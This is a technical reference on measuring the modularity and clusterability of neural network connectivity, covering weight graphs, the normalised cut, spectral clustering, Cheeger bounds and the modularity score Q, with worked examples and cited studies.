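# Measuring the modularity and clusterability of neural network connectivity

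## What it means for a neural network to have modules

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it, by passing numbers through many simple units with adjustable connections between them. A training algorithm adjusts these connections over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. The result is a set of connection strengths, sometimes hundreds of billions of them, with no labels explaining what each one does.

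Modularity is the degree to which a neural network divides into parts that are fairly independent of one another. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (Amer and Maul, 2019) describes modular systems as ones that break down into "relatively independent, replicable, and composable subsystems". That description covers both how the parts are connected and what they do, and a network can be modular in one sense but not the other. The connections are easier to measure, because a researcher can read every connection strength in an artificial network directly, whereas finding out what a part does takes experiments. To measure the connections, a researcher can treat the network as a graph (a set of points with lines between them) and run an algorithm that looks for groups of points with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups.

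### Neurons, layers and weights

A neuron is a unit that holds a single number, its activation. To compute it, the network multiplies each of the neuron's inputs by a weight (the strength of that connection, positive or negative), adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and puts the sum through a fixed function $f$:

$$h = f(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

A common choice of $f$ is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Another is tanh, which maps any sum into the range from −1 to 1. The function must be nonlinear, because otherwise any stack of layers would reduce to a single matrix multiplication.

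In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), neurons are arranged in layers, and every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next, with no other connections. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) trained MLPs with four hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 256 neurons each to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images. Such a network has 784 inputs, ten outputs and just under 400,000 weights. After ordinary training it is dense, meaning that nearly all the possible connections between adjacent layers have non-zero weight.

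A convolutional neural network (CNN), which is designed for images, slides small grids of weights called filters across the picture. Each filter produces a map of responses called a channel. Because a filter applies the same weights at every position, it makes sense to treat its channel as one unit, and Filan and colleagues use channels rather than single neurons as the points of the graph.

A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes sequences. At each time step, its hidden neurons receive the new input and the layer's activations from the previous step, so any neuron in the layer can feed into any other.

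The transformer, the design behind current language models, keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each word or word fragment in a text. Attention layers copy information from one position in the text to another, MLP layers work on each position separately, and every layer adds its result to the residual stream. Neurons in distant layers therefore exchange information through the residual stream, which makes it harder to tell which neurons are connected than in a plain MLP.

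### How training shapes the weights

Training repeatedly adjusts every weight in a network to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Researchers often make additions to this procedure, usually to stop the network from memorising its examples or to make it smaller, and four of these additions also change the wiring.

An L2 penalty adds the sum of the squared weights, times a small constant, to the loss. An L1 penalty uses the sum of their absolute values instead. This difference affects the network's wiring. The L2 penalty pulls each weight toward zero in proportion to its size, so it shrinks large weights a lot but small ones hardly at all, and few reach zero. The L1 penalty pulls on all weights with equal strength, so a small weight that contributes little goes all the way to zero.

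Dropout switches off a random share of the neurons, often half, at each training step, and leaves them all on after training. No neuron can then depend on one particular other neuron. The procedure doesn't refer to groups of neurons, so it takes experiments to find out how dropout affects the grouping of connections.

Weight pruning removes connections. The usual algorithm sets the smallest weights to zero, holds them there, and continues training so that the remaining weights can compensate. Filan and colleagues pruned their MLPs until 90% of the weights were zero, leaving about 40,000 of the original 400,000. The networks still classified about 98% of the test digits correctly.

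### Sparse, clusterable, modular in function, interpretable

A network is sparse when it has few of the connections it could have. For example, if a layer of 1,000 neurons feeds another layer of 1,000, and each neuron in the first layer connects to only ten in the second, 99% of the possible connections are missing.

Whether a sparse layer is also clusterable depends on where its connections go. Suppose a layer joins 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others, with ten connections per neuron. If the neurons on each side fall into ten blocks of 100 and every connection stays within its block, the layer splits into ten groups with no connections between them. If each neuron's partners are instead chosen at random, even the best division into two equal halves leaves about a fifth of the connections or more running across, by a standard eigenvalue bound for random graphs. Such a layer is an expander, a graph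 with few edges in which every set of nodes that is not too large has many edges leading out of it. *Sparse Neural Networks Topologies* (2017) describes layers of this kind, on the ground that random assignment yields an expander with high probability. *Deep Expander Networks* (2017) uses expanders deliberately, to keep neurons well connected after most of the connections have been removed. A sparse network can thus be hard to split by design. A dense layer can be clusterable with no connection missing, if the weights inside the blocks are large and the weights between them tiny. The two usual scores can therefore both take account of the sizes of the weights. These are the normalised cut, which adds up the share of each group's connection weight that leaves the group, and the modularity score Q, which compares the weight inside groups with what random rewiring would put there.

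A network is modular in function when its parts do separate jobs. The usual test, borrowed from the study of brain injuries, is to switch off one part of the network (a lesion, or ablation) and see what the network can no longer do. Suppose a network reads two digits side by side. If removing one group of neurons ruins its reading of the left digit but not the right, and removing another group does the reverse, this double dissociation is good evidence that the two jobs rely on separate parts of the network.

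Clusterable wiring does not guarantee a division of labour. If two copies of the same digit classifier run side by side and their outputs are averaged, the wiring splits perfectly, but both halves do the same job. That example is artificial, but training can produce something similar. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built a recurrent network from two modules of 25 neurons and gave each module its own digit. The correct answer depended on whether the two digits had the same parity (both odd or both even), so in principle each module could recognise its own digit and pass a single bit to the other. Specialisation was still weak in networks with Q above 0.4, and it rose sharply only near 0.5, the maximum for two equal modules. At Q = 0.4, one in nine of the possible connections between the modules is present, or about 70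 in each direction, which is a lot of capacity for one bit. This is a toy network, so it does not show how often larger ones behave the same way.

A network can also have separate functions without having a separate group of neurons for each. Suppose it has to carry two unrelated quantities, $a$ and $b$, and one neuron holds $a+b$ while another holds $a-b$. Switching off either neuron damages both quantities. But the sum of the two activations depends only on $a$ and their difference only on $b$, so removing the "sum" direction from the pair's joint activity destroys $a$ and leaves $b$ intact. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found this kind of arrangement in tanh RNNs trained on eleven cognitive tasks. For two tasks that share no computation, switching off the neurons most specialised for each gave no double dissociation,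 whereas removing suitable directions gave a clear one. An analysis that sorts whole neurons into groups cannot find modules of this sort.

Last, a part is interpretable when a person can explain how it works. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. In one model they could explain how the network closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron responds to any opening mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. This circuit is interpretable but not an isolated cluster, since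 41 connections join its four components to the rest of the network and it uses only nine of them. A part can also have a clear function without being interpretable. A lesion that stops the network from reading the left digit shows where the network does this, but the experimenter may still not know how.

A structural module is a group of neurons that can be identified from the wiring alone. A functional module is a part of the network that can be identified from its behaviour, for example by which task fails when the part is removed. Neuroscience offers a reason not to infer one from the other. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) point out that a complete map of the neurons and connections of the worm *C. elegans* was not enough to describe how its nervous system gives rise to its behaviour.

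### Why look for modules

Modularity is useful mainly because an analyst can inspect what each module does and then combine the findings to understand the whole system, as Filan and colleagues point out. Nobody can understand 400,000 weights at once, let alone hundreds of billions. Amer and Maul add that engineers can locate errors more easily in a modular system and extend it without disturbing the parts that already work.

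Studying a neural network one part at a time depends on two conditions. Little information must pass between the parts, because otherwise studying one alone leaves out most of what drives it. The parts must also have different jobs. If a network splits into a dozen groups that each do a little of everything, there is no division of work for an analyst to learn about by studying one group.

It is also not obvious why a trained network should have modules. The loss rewards correct outputs, so a tangled network that gives correct outputs scores as well as a modular one. Biologists faced the same puzzle earlier. Natural selection also rewards performance, yet modularity is widespread in metabolic pathways, gene regulation and brains.

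### Where the idea comes from

Simulated evolution toward one fixed goal usually produces non-modular networks. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* describes how even a network that starts out modular soon acquires connections that raise its fitness and reduce its modularity. In 2005, Kashtan and Alon proposed that changing goals lead to modularity. In their simulations, the goal switched between tasks that combined the same sub-goals in different ways, which they called modularly varying goals. The networks evolved a module for each sub-goal and adapted to each switch by rapidly changing the connections between modules. According to *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, however, the effect appears only at certain rates of change and can fail with other types of network, and it is unclear how many natural environments vary in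 this way.

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested whether modularity evolves because connections take resources to build and run. They evolved small networks that received an eight-pixel "retina" and had to answer whether a target pattern was present on both its left half and its right half. In one set of 50 runs they selected only for correct answers. In another they also selected, less strongly, for short total wiring. After 25,000 generations, the modularity score Q was 0.42 with this wiring penalty and 0.18 without it. When they cut each network at its best two-way split, the left and right inputs fell into different groups in 56% of the runs with the penalty and in none of the runs without it. The networks evolved with the penalty also had a higher median score, 100% against 98%. They argue that perfect networks exist at every level of modularity,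 so selection for performance alone does not favour modular ones, but the perfect networks with the least wiring are modular.

One of their further tests used a problem without natural parts. The network had to detect whether any four pixels were on, so it needed information from the whole retina. The connection cost still raised Q, though less than on the left-and-right problem. Penalizing connections can therefore produce groups in the wiring even when the task has no obvious sub-tasks.

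The result for evolved networks carries over easily to trained ones, because pruning and the L1 penalty both discourage connections. Filan and colleagues cite the 2013 result as their reason for pruning. Research on biology has since suggested other training penalties that might produce modularity. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) derives one from the noise in neurons, which grows with their activity. The wiring became more modular as the noise grew more steeply with activity, though not in a purely linear network.

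These results come from small networks, often with a pressure towards modularity built into the selection or the loss. For networks trained in the ordinary way, two questions remain open. The first is whether the wiring splits into groups more cleanly than we would expect if the same weights were arranged randomly, which can be answered from the weights alone. The second is whether those groups correspond to parts of the computation. Answering it requires experiments on the running network, and the hope of understanding a network one part at a time depends on the answer.

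## Normalised cut and spectral clustering of the weight graph

The normalised cut is a score for a proposed division of a graph, and spectral clustering is an algorithm that searches for a division with a good score. Filan and colleagues applied both to a graph built from a network's weights. They took the methods from Jianbo Shi and Jitendra Malik, who published them in 2000 as a way to divide a photograph into regions.

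### From weights to a graph

In the weight graph of an MLP, every neuron is a node, including the input pixels and the outputs. Two neurons in adjacent layers share an edge if the weight between them is not zero, and the strength of the edge is the absolute value of that weight. The digit classifier with four hidden layers of 256 neurons becomes a graph of 784 + 1,024 + 10 = 1,818 nodes. In the symmetric adjacency matrix $A$, the entry $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the edge between neurons $i$ and $j$, or zero if they share none. Pruning sometimes removes all of a neuron's weights. Such a neuron plays no part in the computation, and Filan and colleagues leave it out of the graph.

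In the graph of a CNN, each channel is a node. A channel acts on a channel in the next layer through one slice of a filter, often a 3×3 grid of weights. The strength of the edge between them is the slice's L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Filan and colleagues got essentially similar results with the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squares). They leave out the input channels and the final fully connected layers. Their smallest CNN has three convolutional layers of 64 channels, so its graph has 192 nodes and up to 8,192 edges, each reducing nine weights to one number.

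Many CNNs also have batch normalisation between their convolutional layers. It subtracts the average from each channel's responses, divides them by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and multiplies them by a learned factor $\gamma$. The raw weights into a channel are then a poor guide to its influence, because doubling them all would also double $\sigma$ and leave the next layer's input unchanged. Filan and colleagues therefore divide the weights by $\sigma$ and multiply them by $\gamma$ before they build the graph. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) does the same with the factor $\gamma/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant.

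### What the graph leaves out

Taking absolute values discards the difference between excitatory and inhibitory connections. Suppose two hidden neurons both compute $\text{ReLU}(0.9x)$, and an output neuron adds 0.9 times the first and subtracts 0.9 times the second. The two contributions cancel, so the output does not depend on $x$, but in the weight graph four strong edges still connect $x$ to the output through the hidden neurons. The usual form of spectral clustering requires nonnegative edge weights, which explains the absolute values, but other versions allow negative weights. *Spectral Theory of Unsigned and Signed Graphs Applications to Graph Clustering* (2016) surveys both kinds.

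The graph also omits the biases and does not depend on the inputs the network receives. A ReLU neuron with a large negative bias can output zero for every image in a dataset, yet its edges count in full. The weights from a pixel that is black in every image also count in full.

The graph's edges have no direction either, so a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights count the same. In a CNN, the L1 norm discards the pattern inside each slice, so a slice that detects vertical edges and one that blurs the image produce the same edge strength if their absolute weights have the same sum.

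Hod and colleagues also tried a graph that uses data. They ran a validation set (images kept out of training) through the network and joined every pair of neurons with an edge weighted by the square of their Spearman correlation, which measures how consistently one neuron's activation rises or falls with the other's. They used the activations before the ReLU because the size of a negative value may still carry information. This graph is much denser than the weight graph because it can join neurons in distant layers. Squaring the correlation discards its sign, a shortcoming it shares with the weight graph.

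### Scoring a division

The degree of a neuron is the total strength of its edges, and the volume of a set of neurons $X$ is the sum of their degrees:

$$d_i = \sum_j A_{ij}, \qquad \text{vol}(X) = \sum_{i \in X} d_i$$

Write $\bar{X}$ for all the neurons outside $X$, and $W(X,\bar{X})$ for the total strength of the edges between $X$ and $\bar{X}$. The normalised cut, or n-cut, of a partition into clusters $X_1, \dots, X_k$ is

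$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i,\bar{X_i})}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

Each term is the fraction of one cluster's edge weight that leads outside the cluster. An edge inside a cluster counts twice in the volume, once for each end, and an edge that leaves the cluster counts once.

A network of six neurons is enough to see the formula at work. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, arranged as two parallel streams. Each weight within a stream is 0.9 and each weight across the streams is 0.1, so both weight matrices are

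$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

With the two streams as the clusters, the cut is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, because four edges of weight 0.1 run between them, two in each weight layer. Each input and output has degree 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. Each hidden neuron has edges on both sides, so its degree is 2. The volume of each stream is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the n-cut is 0.4/4 + 0.4/4 = 0.2.

Dividing by volume keeps the score from favouring trivial splits. Gallier (2013), in *Notes on Elementary Spectral Graph Theory*, points out that the smallest cut often separates a single node from everything else. If the small network had a third input, with a single weight of 0.05 to the first hidden neuron, cutting off that input would sever an edge weight of only 0.05, against 0.4 for separating the streams. Minimising the cut alone would therefore isolate the input. But all of the new neuron's weight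 leaves its cluster of one, so its term in the n-cut is 1 and the total is about 1.01, while separating the streams still scores about 0.2.

The n-cut ranges from 0, when no edge joins any two clusters, to $k$, when no cluster has any edge inside it. A layered network reaches $k$ if each layer is a cluster, because every edge then leaves its cluster. The six-neuron network scores 3 out of 3 this way. If instead the weights are all alike and each cluster takes an equal share of every layer, only one in $k$ of a neuron's partners is in its own cluster, and the n-cut is $k-1$. Filan and colleagues use 12 clusters, for which that value is 11. Even before training, the algorithm finds somewhat better partitions of their MLPs, with n-cuts of 10.2 to 10.4. A score of 9 is low for 12 clusters but impossible for 8, so n-cuts for different numbers of clusters are not comparable.

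N-cuts from different papers are also not always comparable. Hod and colleagues define the n-cut with a factor of ½ in front of the sum, so their formula gives 0.1 for the six-neuron network, while the formula of Filan and colleagues gives 0.2. Hod and colleagues cite von Luxburg (2007). *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* gives the formula both with and without the ½ and treats the two versions as equal. Under its own definitions they differ by a factor of two, and its later derivations need the version without the ½. The values below all use the definition of Filan and colleagues.

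### The n-cut as a probability

The n-cut has a more intuitive reading, which Filan and colleagues derive in an appendix. Cut every edge in the middle, so that each of its two neurons keeps a stub, and give each stub the full weight of the edge. The stubs in cluster $X_i$ then have a total weight of $\text{vol}(X_i)$, and the ones that lead outside have a total weight of $W(X_i,\bar{X_i})$. Now pick one of the $k$ clusters at random, each with the same chance, and then pick a stub in that cluster with probability proportional to its weight. The chance that it leads outside is

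$$P(\text{outside}) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{W(X_i,\bar{X_i})}{\text{vol}(X_i)} = \frac{\text{n-cut}}{k}$$

Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's weight that leaves it, which is easier to interpret than the n-cut itself. For the six-neuron network this is 0.2/2, or 10%, which matches the weights, since one unit in ten crosses between the streams. An n-cut of 9 with 12 clusters means that on average 75% of a cluster's weight leaves it.

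The procedure picks each cluster with equal probability, whatever its size, so small clusters can dominate the score when cluster sizes differ greatly. Suppose a graph has one cluster with volume 10 and another with volume 990, and edges of total weight 5 run between them. Half of the small cluster's weight leaves it, compared with about 0.5% of the large cluster's, and the procedure averages these shares to give about 25%. A stub picked from the whole graph would cross the boundary only 1% of the time.

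Von Luxburg gives a closely related result about a random walk in which the walker chooses each edge with probability proportional to its strength. For two clusters, the n-cut is the probability that a walker who starts in the first cluster steps into the second, plus the probability of the reverse. She states the result for graphs that are not bipartite. A graph is bipartite if its nodes can be split into two sets with edges only between the sets, and the weight graph of an MLP is bipartite because every edge joins an odd-numbered layer to an even-numbered one. The result still holds for this graph, because it concerns a single step from a starting node chosen with probability proportional to degree, and being bipartite only affects where the walker ends up in the long run.

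The walker moves backwards as readily as forwards, whereas a signal in the network passes through every layer, and the mixing between streams accumulates. Suppose all the inputs to the six-neuron network are positive, so that its ReLU neurons pass on their sums unchanged. The first output then depends on the first input with strength 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and on the second input with strength 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. So 18% of the output's dependence is on the other stream, though only 10% of the weight crosses between streams. If the two streams ran through five weight layers, as in the MLPs of Filan and colleagues, the figure would be 34%, and the n-cut would still be 0.2. A network with a low n-cut can therefore have considerable mixing between clusters by the time the signal reaches the output.

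Rescaling is a more awkward problem, because it changes the n-cut without changing what the network does. If the weights into a ReLU neuron (and its bias) grow by a factor of ten and the weights out of it shrink by the same factor, the network computes the same function. Rescaling the first hidden neuron of the six-neuron network this way changes its edges to the inputs to 9 and 1, and its edges to the outputs to 0.09 and 0.01. The n-cut of the two streams rises from 0.2 to 0.31. The streams are also no longer the best partition, since the first output now has a stronger edge to the second hidden neuron (0.1) than to the first (0.09). Moving that output to the other cluster lowers the n-cut to 0.30.

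Filan and colleagues discuss neuron rescaling in an experiment where they trained networks with a penalty that favours clusterable weights. Training could have reduced the penalty by rescaling neurons, which would not make the network more modular "in any real sense". To prevent this, they rescaled each hidden neuron after every training step so that its incoming weights and bias had a combined L2 norm of $\sqrt{2}$. Their basic definition of the weight graph does not include this step, so two networks that compute the same function can have different n-cuts. Ordinary training does not reward a low n-cut, so there is less reason to expect a systematic distortion, but the L1 and L2 penalties do affect how weight is spread between a neuron's inputs and outputs.

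### Searching for a good partition

The n-cut scores a given partition. To judge whether a network is clusterable, a researcher wants the partition with the lowest n-cut. Finding it is NP-hard, which means that an efficient algorithm that always found it would also solve a large family of other problems for which no efficient algorithm is known. Trying every partition is infeasible, since 1,818 neurons can form two groups in about $10^{547}$ ways. The number of partitions does not fully explain the difficulty, because the plain minimum cut for two clusters has just as many and is easy to compute. The n-cut is harder because it has volumes in the denominator, so whether a neuron belongs in a group depends on the total weight of everything else in the group, and choosing items so that their totals balance is itself a hard problem.

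Spectral clustering gets round this by solving an easier problem and converting the answer. Let $D$ be the matrix with the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The graph Laplacian is $L = D - A$, and for any list of numbers $f$, one for each neuron,

$$f^\top L f = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}(f_i - f_j)^2$$

The right-hand side is small when neurons with strong edges between them have similar numbers. Von Luxburg shows how to turn a partition into two clusters $X$ and $\bar{X}$ into such a list. Every neuron in $X$ gets the number $\sqrt{\text{vol}(\bar{X})/\text{vol}(X)}$, and every other neuron gets $-\sqrt{\text{vol}(X)/\text{vol}(\bar{X})}$. With these numbers,

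$$\text{n-cut}(X,\bar{X}) = \frac{f^\top L f}{f^\top D f}$$

The task is then to minimise the ratio on the right over all lists of this two-valued form. The relaxation lets each neuron have any number, as long as the numbers, weighted by degree, add up to zero. This condition rules out the useless answer of giving every neuron the same number.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The exact solution $f$ to the relaxed problem is the eigenvector of the normalised Laplacian, $L_{\text{norm}} = D^{-1}L$, with the second-smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_2$, and the minimum of the ratio is $\lambda_2$ itself. For more than two clusters, a similar derivation gives the $k$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Filan and colleagues use the following algorithm.

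1. Compute $A$, $D$ and $L_{\text{norm}}$ from the weights.
2. Find the $k$ eigenvectors of $L_{\text{norm}}$ with the smallest eigenvalues.
3. Put the eigenvectors side by side as the columns of a table. Each neuron now has a row of $k$ numbers, which serve as its coordinates in a $k$-dimensional space.
4. Group the rows with k-means. This algorithm starts from $k$ provisional centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats.

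They then use the n-cut of the resulting partition as the n-cut of the network. A lower value means higher absolute clusterability.

If a graph consists of $k$ separate pieces with no edges between them, $L_{\text{norm}}$ has exactly $k$ eigenvalues equal to zero, and their eigenvectors are constant on each piece. All the neurons in a piece then have identical rows, so k-means can recover the pieces directly. Weak edges between the pieces change this structure only slightly. In the six-neuron network, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.2, 1, 1, 1.8 and 2. The first eigenvector is 1 for every neuron, and the second is 1 throughout the first stream and −1 throughout the second, so k-means separates the two streams. Their n-cut of 0.2 equals $\lambda_2$, which proves that no other split into two has a lower n-cut.

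The researcher has to choose the number of clusters, $k$. One common guide is a large gap between consecutive eigenvalues. In the six-neuron network, the second eigenvalue is 0.2 and the third is 1, which suggests two clusters. Filan and colleagues used $k = 12$ for all their networks, and found similar results for pruned MLPs with $k$ set to 4, 7 and 10. Hod and colleagues used 16 for small networks and 32 for large ones. Fixing $k$ makes networks easier to compare, but the algorithm returns $k$ groups even if the wiring has a different number of clusters or none.

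The result of k-means depends on its starting centres, which are chosen at random. The software therefore runs it from several starts, ten by default, and keeps the best result. Filan and colleagues used 100 starts for networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, because the clusterings of these larger networks were less stable.

Computing eigenvectors is also slow for large graphs. *GANC* (Tabatabaei, Coates and Rabbat, 2011) gives the running time of spectral methods as $O(n^3)$ for $n$ nodes, so a graph with ten times as many nodes takes about a thousand times as long. Its algorithm starts with every node in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the pair of clusters that improves the score most. On sparse graphs, its running time grows only a little faster than the number of nodes, and the paper reports n-cuts comparable to those of spectral clustering.

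### How close the search comes to the best partition

The relaxed problem allows every list of numbers that comes from a real partition, along with many others, so its minimum cannot be higher than the true one. For $k$ clusters, that minimum is the sum of the $k$ smallest eigenvalues, so no partition can have an n-cut below this sum. Subtracting the sum from a partition's n-cut therefore gives an upper limit on how much the n-cut could be reduced.

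An upper limit is harder to establish. Von Luxburg writes that there is "no guarantee whatsoever" on how the result compares with the exact solution, and illustrates this with the "cockroach graph", a ladder-shaped graph with the rungs missing from one half. With 400 nodes, the best way to halve it is to cut the two rails in the middle, which severs two edges. Unnormalised spectral clustering instead cuts lengthwise through all 100 rungs. *Community detection in graphs* (2009) also states that it is unclear how close spectral clustering can come to the exact solution.

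The *Lecture Notes on Spectral Graph Methods* (2016), though they recommend von Luxburg's tutorial, warn that some of its claims about such guarantees are incorrect. A limit does exist, and it comes from the Cheeger inequalities. Lee, Oveis Gharan and Trevisan (2011), in *Multi-way spectral partitioning and higher-order Cheeger inequalities*, state them in terms of the expansion of a set, $\phi(X) = W(X,\bar{X})/\text{vol}(X)$, which is the same fraction that appears in the n-cut. Let $\rho(k)$ be the lowest value that the worst of $k$ separate sets can have. For two sets,

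$$\frac{\lambda_2}{2} \le \rho(2) \le \sqrt{2\lambda_2}$$

In the six-neuron network, $\rho(2)$ is 0.1, which equals the lower limit, and the upper limit is 0.63. To find a partition that meets the upper limit, one can sort the nodes by their entries in the second eigenvector, try every split of the sorted list, and keep the best.

This guarantee is weak because of the square root. If $\lambda_2$ is 0.0001, the method finds a set with an expansion of at most 0.014, while the best possible could be as low as 0.00005, nearly 300 times smaller. Spectral methods can therefore miss the best partition by a large factor, as on the cockroach graph, without violating the Cheeger inequality, which still limits how bad the result can be when the eigenvalue is small.

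Lee and colleagues proved the corresponding result for any number of sets:

$$\frac{\lambda_k}{2} \le \rho(k) \le C k^2 \sqrt{\lambda_k}$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the graph. A graph thus has $k$ eigenvalues close to zero exactly when it has $k$ separate sets that each keep most of their weight inside. The upper limit is loose when $k$ is as large as 12. Expansion can never exceed 1, and if $C$ is 1, the right-hand side falls below 1 only when $\lambda_{12}$ is less than about 0.00005. Only a graph that is already almost in 12 pieces has so small a twelfth eigenvalue. They also prove a sharper version, $C\sqrt{\lambda_{2k}\log k}$, which covers more graphs but depends on an eigenvalue further up the list.

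None of these results covers the algorithm that Filan and colleagues run. Lee and colleagues replace the k-means step with a random geometric division of the points, and leave open whether k-means can be analysed in this setting. Later theory, such as *Partitioning Well-Clustered Graphs* (2014), deals with graphs that have clear clusters, which excludes trained networks where most of the weight runs between clusters. For these networks, the n-cut from spectral clustering is best understood as an upper bound on the lowest possible n-cut, because there may be a better partition that the algorithm did not find.

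A low n-cut can also mislead even when the algorithm works perfectly. Filan and colleagues occasionally got n-cuts near zero from MLPs trained with an L2 penalty, seemingly because small groups of neurons had become effectively disconnected from the rest. Eleven such groups, plus one cluster containing all the remaining neurons, give 12 terms close to zero, even if that large cluster has no modular structure. Filan and colleagues retrained these networks until the n-cut was well above zero. This was reasonable, but it means that their L2 results exclude some networks because of their n-cut, the score being studied.

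The other case concerns depth. A layered network always has a low n-cut between its early and late layers, because only one layer of weights joins the two parts. If every weight in their MLP had the same size, a cut between the first and second hidden layers would have an n-cut of 0.34. With two clusters instead of 12, their pruned MLPs had n-cuts of 0.31 to 0.33, so only about 16% of the weight left its cluster. These similar values suggest that the algorithm had split the networks into early and late layers, so the low n-cuts may not indicate strong modularity. Shuffling the weights within each layer leaves such a cut unchanged, and the shuffled networks scored about the same as the trained ones.

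## The modularity score Q and how it relates to the normalised cut

The modularity score Q is the fraction of edge weight inside the groups of a partition, minus the fraction that would lie there if the edges ran at random. Q therefore includes a baseline, while an n-cut has to be compared with one separately. For example, an n-cut of 9 with 12 clusters is hard to interpret without knowing that a network with uniform weights would have an n-cut of about 11. Newman and Girvan (2004) introduced Q in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* because their algorithms divided every network into groups, even a completely random one, and they needed a way to tell good divisions from bad ones.

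### The terms of Q

Let $m$ be the total edge weight of the graph, so that the degrees of all the neurons add up to $2m$. If $c_i$ is the group of neuron $i$, then

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left[A_{ij} - \frac{d_i d_j}{2m}\right]\delta(c_i,c_j)$$

The factor $\delta(c_i,c_j)$ is 1 when the two neurons share a group and 0 otherwise, so only pairs inside a group count. $A_{ij}$ is the actual strength of the edge between them, and $d_id_j/2m$ is the expected strength under Q's null model. This model cuts every edge into two stubs and rejoins the stubs at random, which preserves each neuron's degree. A stub of neuron $i$ therefore meets a stub of neuron $j$ with probability $d_j/2m$.

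Without the subtraction, putting everything in one group would always be the best partition, but the subtraction gives that partition a score of 1 − 1 = 0.

In the six-neuron network with two streams, 3.6 of the 4 units of weight, or 0.9 of the total, lie inside the streams. Each stream has half of the stubs, so random rewiring would put 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 of the weight inside, and Q is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If each layer is a group, no weight lies inside any group and Q is −0.375. *Community Structure in Graphs* (2007) says large negative values can hint at groups with few edges inside them and many between them, as is the case for layers.

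Newman and Girvan found that networks with strong community structure usually have a Q between 0.3 and 0.7. Many later papers treat 0.3 as a threshold, but a layered neural network can exceed it without having any modules (see the section on direction below).

### Converting between Q and the n-cut

Both scores depend on the same two quantities, the volume of each cluster and the weight that leaves it. The conversion below is this reference's own calculation from the two definitions. Grouping the sum in Q by cluster gives

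$$Q = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[\frac{\text{vol}(X_i) - W(X_i,\bar{X_i})}{2m} - \left(\frac{\text{vol}(X_i)}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

If all $k$ clusters have the same volume, then $\text{vol}(X_i) = 2m/k$. Each cluster contributes $\frac{1}{k}\left(1 - \frac{W(X_i,\bar{X_i})}{\text{vol}(X_i)}\right) - \frac{1}{k^2}$, and adding these up gives

$$Q = 1 - \frac{\text{n-cut} + 1}{k}$$

For the six-neuron network, the n-cut is 0.2 and $k$ is 2, so Q is 1 − 1.2/2 = 0.4, as before. When the weights are uniform and each cluster takes an equal share of every layer, the n-cut is $k-1$ and Q is 0. With 12 clusters of equal volume, an n-cut of 9 gives a Q of about 0.17.

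The maximum of Q for $k$ equal groups follows by setting the n-cut to zero. It is $1 - 1/k$, which is 0.5 for two groups and about 0.92 for 12. Since n-cut/$k$ is the share of weight that leaves its cluster, the conversion also reads

$$\text{share leaving} = 1 - \frac{1}{k} - Q$$

Two partitions with the same Q can therefore differ greatly in the share of weight that runs between groups. At Q = 0.45, that share is 5% for two equal groups but 47% for 12 equal groups, so comparing Q between networks with different numbers of groups is misleading. Network size causes a similar problem. *Community Structure in Graphs* points out that of two graphs with the same type of modular structure, the larger has the higher Q.

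The conversion fails when the volumes differ, because the n-cut counts every cluster equally while Q weights each one by its volume. Q is the safer score when a network has small disconnected groups, like those that gave Filan and colleagues n-cuts near zero. If eleven such groups each hold 0.1% of the volume, Q is only 0.02, because random rewiring would also leave nearly all the weight inside the one large remaining cluster.

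### Weighted graphs

Newman and Girvan defined Q for edges that are either present or absent. In *Analysis of weighted networks*, Newman extended it by replacing an edge of weight 3 with three parallel edges of weight 1, and showed that the same formula then holds with weights in place of counts, which gives the form above. This form requires nonnegative weights, so a neural network's weights must be replaced by their absolute values.

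Newman also tested how much edge weights help an algorithm that finds groups by removing edges one at a time. His networks had 128 nodes in four groups, and each node had as many edges to other groups as within its own. Without weights, the algorithm could not find the groups. When edges within groups were more than 1.5 times as strong as edges between them, it placed over three quarters of the nodes correctly, and above a ratio of 2, essentially all of them. He warned that this works only if the weights measure closeness. For example, traffic between Los Angeles and Tokyo is heavy, but the cities are neither close nor similar.

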